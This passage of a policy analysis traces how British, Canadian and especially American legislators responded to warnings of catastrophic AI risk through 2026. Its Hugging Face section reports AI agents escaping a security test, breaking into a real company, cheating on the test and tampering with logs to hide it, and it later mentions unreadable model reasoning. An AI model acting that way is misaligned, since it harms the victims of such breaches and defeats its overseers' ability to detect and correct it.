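Miotti testified with a colleague, Samuel. The other witnesses Miotti names are Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who has written with the originator of ControlAI's campaign; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and the AI researcher David Krueger. All of them are worried about superintelligence. Miotti's list is incomplete, so sceptics may have testified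 too. If they did not, Canadian MPs heard much less disagreement than exists among experts.

Canadian politicians also had reasons other than ControlAI to take an interest. Hinton and Bengio both live in Canada, and an earlier government bill on AI had died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament before an election. The next government was less keen on regulation. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and rules and should concentrate on the economic benefits.

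Miotti, writing in March 2026, and lgonza, writing in May, both present the hearings themselves as the achievement. Neither reports any recommendation from the hearings or any reply from the government. Committees can hear alarming testimony and then recommend only further study, and Canadian governments are free to ignore committee recommendations.

ControlAI has since started a campaign in Canada to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Supporting it is a much bigger commitment for a politician than signing the British statement, because it calls for a limit on development itself. If about half of the Canadian politicians ControlAI briefs agree to support a ban, it will be much harder to argue that politicians sign only because signing is easy.

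## The United States, 2023 to 2026: warnings, incidents and legislation

American law matters more than British or Canadian law for restraining the most advanced AI, because most of the leading developers are American. On 25 July 2023 Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Amodei said that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, so that many more people could carry out large attacks. Bengio said that AI more capable than people, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years. Russell asked for a kill switch that developers would have to use if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself.

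The hearing was a formal inquiry, followed only by a public statement. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published the outline of a law that would license developers of advanced AI, but no such law reached a vote.

That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed forums with executives, academics and campaigners. At the first, Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. The forum on "doomsday scenarios" took place in December. The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024. They were most specific about money, recommending at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, and left most questions of regulation to the committees. The forums therefore drew attention to AI but achieved little else.

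In October 2023 President Joe Biden acted without Congress, using a law from the Korean War to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The rule was binding but narrow, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators, from both parties, published a framework for "extreme" AI risks. It covered AI that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, so it dealt more with misuse than with loss of control. It would have required developers of the largest models to get a licence before releasing them. The senators turned the framework into a bill in December, but the bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later, in January 2025.

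### California and New York

State legislatures got further. All three main state bills cited the risk of catastrophe as their reason, and defined catastrophe by the number of deaths or by damage of at least half a billion dollars.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Enacted, September 2025 | Enacted, December 2025 |
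| Written safety plan, published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Developer must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

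Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report in June 2025 favoured transparency. SB 53 closely followed the report's recommendations. AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. They must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, so the law has some bearing on automated research. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it.

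In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to amendments that weakened it and brought it close to SB 53. Both laws set binding safety rules, but neither lets the state stop a company from building or releasing a model.

Congress nearly prevented such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote protected the states' power to act on catastrophic risk, but few senators gave that as their reason. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, wanted to keep state laws that protect children and musicians, and many of her colleagues disliked overriding the states. By November supporters of the ban were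 trying, with Trump's endorsement, to add it to the annual defence bill, according to a letter from Sen. Markey's office (2025). They failed again, and in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and limited it to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a roundtable on AI and American power that members of a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April. The members brought up pornographic deepfakes, energy use, federal workers' chatbots and AI in the war with Iran, and many were also worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, an invited expert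 from a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill people, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place. Members of both parties gave the subject their attention at the roundtable, but they drafted and recommended nothing.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a broad AI bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft came after Illinois passed a safety bill for the most advanced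 models and the White House issued an executive order on AI security.

Eight days later, on 12 June, the administration used an export law to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more drastic step than any of these bills required. The suspension stopped the company from offering finished models, but the law was meant for another purpose and the administration acted without any published standard. Some Democrats who wanted AI regulated objected. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office notes that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension. Its signers feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without warning.

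The White House also had a voluntary scheme, under Executive Order 14409, for reviewing new models before release. On 4 August, Sen. Warner's office complained that the scheme's standards were opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). More than two dozen advocates later asked the government to publish the rules, IAPP reported, and a nonprofit sued to obtain them.

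### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the best public account two months later in Senate testimony, which appears in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to measure their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

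Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, for example by interfering with logs. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that larger effort.

This gave legislators evidence about danger rather than speed. Agents had pursued something their developer did not want, worked together on it and tried to cover it up. It was not a full loss of control, because people regained control and could reconstruct much of what had happened. It also happened during a test of hacking, where agents had reason to behave like hackers. But the victim was a real company, so legislators no longer had to take a researcher's laboratory experiment on trust.

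The episode also complicated the usual argument about China. According to the letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office, the company that OpenAI's model had breached needed a Chinese model for its forensic investigation because American models' refusals got in the way. A rule that makes models refuse more requests can therefore hamper people investigating an attack.

### Two bills in two days

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents, preserve the records and keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Rep. Lieu's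 office cites the attack on Hugging Face and the awkwardness of using an export law against Anthropic's models as the reasons for the bill. ControlAI backed the bill but said the risk of extinction from superintelligence needed more work.

The bill contains roughly what Russell had asked for almost exactly three years earlier, but it might not have prevented the attack, because nobody can use a kill switch until they know something is wrong, and OpenAI's agents had spent days hiding what they were doing. The requirements to report incidents and keep records could be more useful than the switch, because they would help investigators and other developers learn from the first such failure before a worse one.

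The same day, three House members from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the safety parts of Obernolte and Trahan's draft. The act places more duties on richer companies (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
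| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI in three years | Also give a licensed outside verifier access to all records at any time |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This emergency power would go beyond ordinary safety rules. The Act would also cover a model that a company used only in its own laboratory, which Britain's NC12 would not have done.

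The standard the verifiers would apply is weaker than it looks. A company would pass if its precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This resembles the decision rule for precautions, but it would allow large risks if the promised benefits were large enough. If a company could show that a model would bring $500 billion of benefits, the standard would allow almost a 5 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The people who would bear that loss might reasonably want a lower limit, whatever the benefits.

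The fines are substantial but bearable. A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A single violation that lasted a full quarter would cost up to about $92 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Defying an order for that long would cost up to about 5 percent of that revenue. Deliberate defiance would also be a crime.

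The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. A legislator worried about catastrophe might accept that in exchange for stronger national rules. But if Congress later weakened those rules or officials did not enforce them, the states could not easily fill the gap.

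In the White House's first response, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the incident and monitored the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 of them signed. They wanted governments to have the tools to slow automated AI research if necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

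This cautious request came from many insiders, but it had less visible effect in Congress than one resignation did six weeks later. When members pressed for action in August, they cited the hacks. Lieu told CNBC that unauthorised attacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill had been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July and was still there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

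### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and suggested a pause as a possible solution. Current Anthropic employees backed him up, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years.

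By Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. Even 60 members would be about one in nine of the 535 in Congress. They also disagreed about what to do. Lieu promoted his kill switch, Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted a pause, and Moran, who had sponsored the kill switch with Lieu, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

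Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a select committee on AI with the power to summon witnesses. His office's announcement, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, cites Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger. Gallego argued that Congress did not need to resolve experts' disagreements about timelines or probabilities before responding. He was applying the argument for acting on uncertain warnings to one of the least demanding steps Congress could take. His proposed subjects for the committee ranged from children's safety to energy, so it could spend most of its time on issues other than catastrophe.

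Senators also sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the Hugging Face attack, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports. Hawley's letter had 16 questions and announced a formal investigation by his subcommittee. A committee can investigate something that has happened more easily than a forecast.

On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing, scheduled to last an hour, for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Sanders cited Coxon's post in his invitation, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark said afterwards that concern was finally breaking through in Washington, but he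 is a campaigner and had helped to give the briefing. The senators' later actions are better evidence of its effect, and by the end of the month those who attended had not voted on any AI legislation.

### The Senate bill that stalled

The most promising response was a safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the senators might introduce it the following week.

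The draft Senate bill would have imposed a "duty of care" on AI developers. The senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Such a law would have been stronger than SB 53, under which California cannot stop a release.

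It did not appear. By 16 September the window for acting before the November election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

Other senators had their own bills. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leadership for a vote on theirs. Their bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned another kill-switch bill. None of these bills was scheduled for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

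On 23 September Sanders and his allies unveiled the most ambitious proposal, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If Congress passed it, the United States would reach the highest level of response, limits on development itself. Only a few members support the bill, so it is still closer to a public statement, but it gives campaigners the text that many congressional staffers had asked for in 2023.

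The leaders who decide which bills get a vote showed less urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of planning a broader one. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won. Thune was a partial exception because he took part in the Senate talks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

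### A moral bond and a hearing

On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives in private. The executives signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding", but companies could break it without legal consequences. Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, so the federal government's position had barely changed in this respect in three years.

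The next day Kokotajlo testified before Hawley's subcommittee. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) gives the hearing's subject as securing the country against attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties.

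Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. He had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that existing negligence and consumer protection laws might apply, but that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. He recommended strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company would pay even if it had been careful.

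Liability appeals to legislators who distrust regulators, because a court sets damages after the harm has happened and nobody has to estimate the probability of harm in advance. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

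Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said the next one might end worse. He recommended independent evaluations throughout development and while companies use models internally, and he wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people. Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

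The senators disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had the same worry. Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. His point makes Chinese safety rules more plausible, but China could control what agents do at home and still race to build more powerful ones. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, was interested in reporting incidents and sharing information, which would do little to slow the United States in any race with China.

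### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so the result is not a mandate for any particular AI law. But many Democrats had said in September that they would act on AI if they won. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and that the full text was still to come.

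On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Within a day, Sanders and three Democratic senators had demanded action (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Mark Kelly of Arizona called for independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until the next year, as many in his party had planned to do. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said inaction was not an option, and Sanders again asked for an immediate pause.

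Amodei published his own plan on 30 November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require the leading companies to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. If a new model was much stronger than its predecessor, the company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

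Much of this is already in the FRONTIER Act. The waiting period is new, and it directly addresses the feedback loop in automated research. If a company produced a much stronger model every 180 days, and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the gap between models would grow to 240–270 days and progress from one generation to the next would slow by a quarter to a third. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could continue its research with the old model while it waited. Evaluators would still have two or three months to look for problems before a new model helped develop its successor.

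Sacks rejected the plan, and by early December the White House had shown no sign of dropping its preference for voluntary commitments. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, far more than a bare Democratic majority would provide.

### What has passed and what has not

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. All the binding rules in force or due to take effect were state laws.

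| Measure | Status | Level of response |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Binding safety rules |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Binding safety rules |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Enacted in 2026 | Binding rules on outside verifiers and auditors |
| SB 315, Illinois | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Binding safety rules |
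| FRONTIER Act | Pending, under revision | Binding rules, with emergency limits on development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | Binding rules, with emergency shutdowns |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Pending | Binding safety rules |
| Sanders's superintelligence bill | Pending | Limits on development itself |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's draft | Stalled in September | Binding safety rules |
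| Romney's bill on extreme risks | Expired in January 2025 | Binding safety rules |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Binding safety rules |

For bills that have not passed, the level shown is the one they would reach if they became law. The pending federal bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The two new California laws are the least known of those enacted. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. IAPP points out that neither contains the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. Both deadlines may come too late if automated research arrives on anything like Kokotajlo's timetable. The FRONTIER Act could also override much of this work before it begins.

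### Arguments, incidents, insiders and lobbying

American legislators faced pressure from the arguments of scientists and campaigners, incidents involving AI, statements by company insiders, and lobbying by AI companies. The dates of these events help to separate their effects, though not completely.

| Pressure | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and Amodei testify | July 2023 | A licensing outline in September, but no law |
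| Former insiders testify | September 2024 | No comparable wave of demands |
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack | 21 July 2026 | The kill-switch bill two days later |
| Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | Little visible response of its own |
| Coxon resigns and colleagues agree | 8 September 2026 | Dozens of demands for action by 11 September |
| OpenAI urges Congress to pass a safety law | 9 September 2026 | Overlaps with the response to Coxon |
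| Axios reports insiders' fears | 24 November 2026 | Four senators demand action the next day |

The attack did not prompt the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had been revising their 4 June draft for seven weeks, according to a press release on the website Capitol Releases. The file name of Trahan's summary carries the date 21 July. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had also proposed testing by the National Security Agency before the disclosure. The attack probably drew more attention to both proposals.

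It is harder to tell whether the attack prompted the kill-switch bill. Its sponsors cite the attack, and no public mention of the bill predates the disclosure. But Lieu had accepted the extinction argument long before, kill switches had been under discussion since at least 2023, and two days is a very short time to write a bill with graded responses that involves three government departments. Most likely, the bill's content came mostly from older arguments and the incident determined its timing. Drafts or emails from Lieu's office could confirm this, but they are not public.

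Coxon's post clearly set off the demands of September. They came within three days of his post, but seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, and Gallego and Sanders both named him as a reason to act. He might not have had the same effect without the attack. In September 2024 Saunders and other former insiders gave the Senate a similar warning in person, and no similar demands followed. By 2026 there had been a serious incident, AI was much more capable, current employees agreed with the person who had left, and an election was two months away. Any of these could explain the difference, and one comparison cannot separate their effects.

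The different responses to Coxon and *Pacing the Frontier* fit Soares's advice to speak bluntly and the idea of a costly signal. Coxon spoke of everyone dying and gave up his equity. The letter had over a thousand signatures and came a week after the attack, when members were already paying attention, but it asked in careful language for tools to manage the pace of research, and its signers kept their jobs. However, these are only two events, and journalists may find a resignation easier to write about than a letter.

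The effects of OpenAI's lobbying are nearly impossible to separate from those of Coxon's post. The day after the post, the company emailed congressional offices asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, published its case for mandatory federal rules. Lobbying can hardly explain the emotional tone of the demands, but it may have made them safer to express. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, argued that acting should be easy because "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". OpenAI may also have influenced which laws members considered. It preferred a national framework, and the Senate draft that appeared within days would have overridden state laws, though Republicans had wanted to override them since 2025 for their own reasons.

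The sources who told Gold that Coxon had largely motivated the Senate bill spoke two days after his post. Within another four days, the draft included a duty of care and a way to block models. The negotiators may have worked fast, but they may also have been adapting older ideas. Unnamed sources also have an interest in presenting their bill as the answer to whatever is in the news.

Demands for action are a poor measure of persuasion, because politicians who are already convinced often wait for a news story before they speak. Sanders was pushing for a pause in August, before Coxon resigned, and Lieu had held his views for years. To find out whom Coxon persuaded, a researcher could check which of the dozens of members had mentioned catastrophic risk before 8 September and which sponsored a bill afterwards. A member who had never raised the subject and then co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act would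 be much better evidence of persuasion than another speech from Sanders.

State legislators began work on the enacted laws before the dramatic events. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. California's two 2026 bills dated from early 2025, and the legislature's session ended on 31 August, more than a week before Coxon resigned. Legislators in California and New York had spent months or years on the subject and accepted weaker bills to get a governor's signature. There was more alarm in Washington in September than there had been in Sacramento or Albany, but congressional leaders had not agreed on a bill to pass.

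## Why convinced legislators often do not legislate

By the autumn of 2026, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action on AI, and a few had been worried about catastrophe for years, but Congress had passed no law on the subject. Politicians who believe the warning still face other obstacles to acting on it, and most of these have little to do with how well it was explained.

### Four days before an election

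Somebody has to study the subject, draft the text, find co-sponsors and negotiate with committees before a bill can pass. Staffers do this while working on dozens of other issues. A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staffers, and many of them work in the district on constituents' problems. Congress stopped funding its own technology advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

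Elections take up much of the remaining time. When the House returned on 14 September 2026, it had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). A complicated bill that no committee had approved could not normally pass that quickly.

But leaders can extend the calendar. House Speaker Mike Johnson told NBC that he would recall members for a vote on AI "if we had the solution", as Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Congress has also moved fast just before an election. On 20 September 2008 the Treasury asked for money to rescue the banks. The House rejected the bill nine days later, the Dow Jones share index fell 7 percent that day, and President George W. Bush signed a revised version on 3 October. Unlike members who wanted to act on AI, members in 2008 had a text, the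 president and the leaders of both parties supported it, and everyone could see within hours the damage that refusing would do.

Advocates have tried to save legislators time by helping to draft legislation, as ControlAI did with its British amendment. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places technology specialists in congressional offices. In 2023 Politico reported that much of the funding for this came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risk from AI. Critics complained that the specialists would promote the foundation's priorities. The complaint is fair, but an office that cannot afford its own expert has to rely on one paid for by someone else.

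### Control of the agenda

In practice, the Speaker decides which bills the House votes on, and the majority leader decides for the Senate. A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders never put it to a vote and it expired. That bill dealt with harm children had already suffered, so doubts about a forecast cannot explain its failure.

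In September 2026, John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he did not see any AI safety proposal reaching a vote, according to Roll Call. Several Republican senators said AI regulation was not discussed in depth at their policy lunch that day.

House members can force a vote with a discharge petition if 218 of them sign it. Petitions seldom succeed, because some members of the majority have to defy their own leaders. One succeeded in November 2025, when four Republicans joined the Democrats to demand the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The sponsors of an AI bill with support from both parties could also try a petition.

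Convinced legislators may have an easier route after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and gain the power to subpoena witnesses. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a list of the inquiries that members have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to become majority leader. On 19 November their fellow Democrat John Hickenlooper wrote to both, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI that would include outside evaluation of models. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that autonomously makes itself more capable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). A leadership contest is one of the few occasions when an ordinary senator can bargain over the agenda, because the candidates need votes.

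### A select committee on AI

AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so many committees can claim jurisdiction over part of it. The three main safety bills of 2026 would give new powers to the departments of commerce, homeland security and energy, which answer to different committees. Each committee has reason to favor a bill that keeps AI under its own jurisdiction.

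Several Democrats therefore want a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to AI. Ruben Gallego proposed one in September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico soon did the same (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ted Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* for a single panel covering both chambers, because it considers the threat from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

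A select committee could hire experts so that hundreds of offices would not each need their own, and it could question witnesses about the whole subject. Hickenlooper thinks it would also keep public attention on AI. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support, but he found that some House members privately disliked it because the panel might clash with existing committees. A select committee could also delay legislation by adding another round of hearings, and leaders could point to it as proof that they had acted.

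Earlier select committees had mixed results. In 2007 House Democrats created one on global warming that had no power to approve bills. John Dingell, who chaired the powerful Energy and Commerce Committee, said such panels were as useful as feathers on a fish. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 went through Energy and Commerce instead, and the Senate never passed it. Republicans closed the select committee in 2011.

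The House select committee on China also lacked the power to approve bills. In March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law within seven weeks. The law was easier to pass because it restricted a Chinese company. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI committee will speed up legislation only if the existing chairs cooperate or the chamber lets it send bills directly to the floor.

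Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer's private forums in 2023 were one reason legislation failed, because the press and public never learned why it was needed. Openness alone would probably not have been enough, since the public hearing with Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio that July did not lead to a law either.

### No agreed remedy

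On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown and other AI company heads supported him, Semafor published Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). Gold and Wu wrote that the sudden agreement among chief executives hid the lack of any consensus in Congress. The executives did not agree on a bill either. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry regulate itself.

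Legislators who share the alarm often want different laws because they imagine different dangers.

| Remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Kill switch | People notice the danger in time, and the AI cannot prevent the shutdown |
| Independent audits | Tests reveal dangerous behaviour before the company relies on the model |
| Liability | The company could pay for the damage, and fears having to |
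| Pause | Other countries stop too, or the leader can afford to lose some of its lead |
| Ban on superintelligence | Governments can define it and detect attempts to build it |

Most legislators can want action without a majority supporting any particular bill. Suppose 70 of the 100 senators want a law, but 30 of them prefer audits, 20 prefer liability and 20 prefer a ban. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so an audit bill needs 30 of the 40 senators who prefer liability or a ban. If only 20 of them will settle for audits, the bill gets 50 votes and fails.

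Legislators are also divided over state law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and she was outside the main Senate negotiations. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed among themselves about how far to go. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes House Democrats torn in June between compromise and sweeping rules, and a leading Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft.

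Some advocates accept a second-best law, as ControlAI did when it supported the kill-switch bill although it wants superintelligence banned. Advocates could learn more by asking each legislator which bills they would vote for instead of which they like best. A select committee could recommend one remedy for Congress to adopt, as Governor Newsom's expert panel did for California after SB 1047.

### The argument about China

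Johnson's main objection to a moratorium is that "we will lose our edge to China". President Trump similarly says, "Whoever wins AI wins." The argument is that if the United States holds back alone, Chinese developers will catch up and the world will face the same dangerous technology, controlled by a rival.

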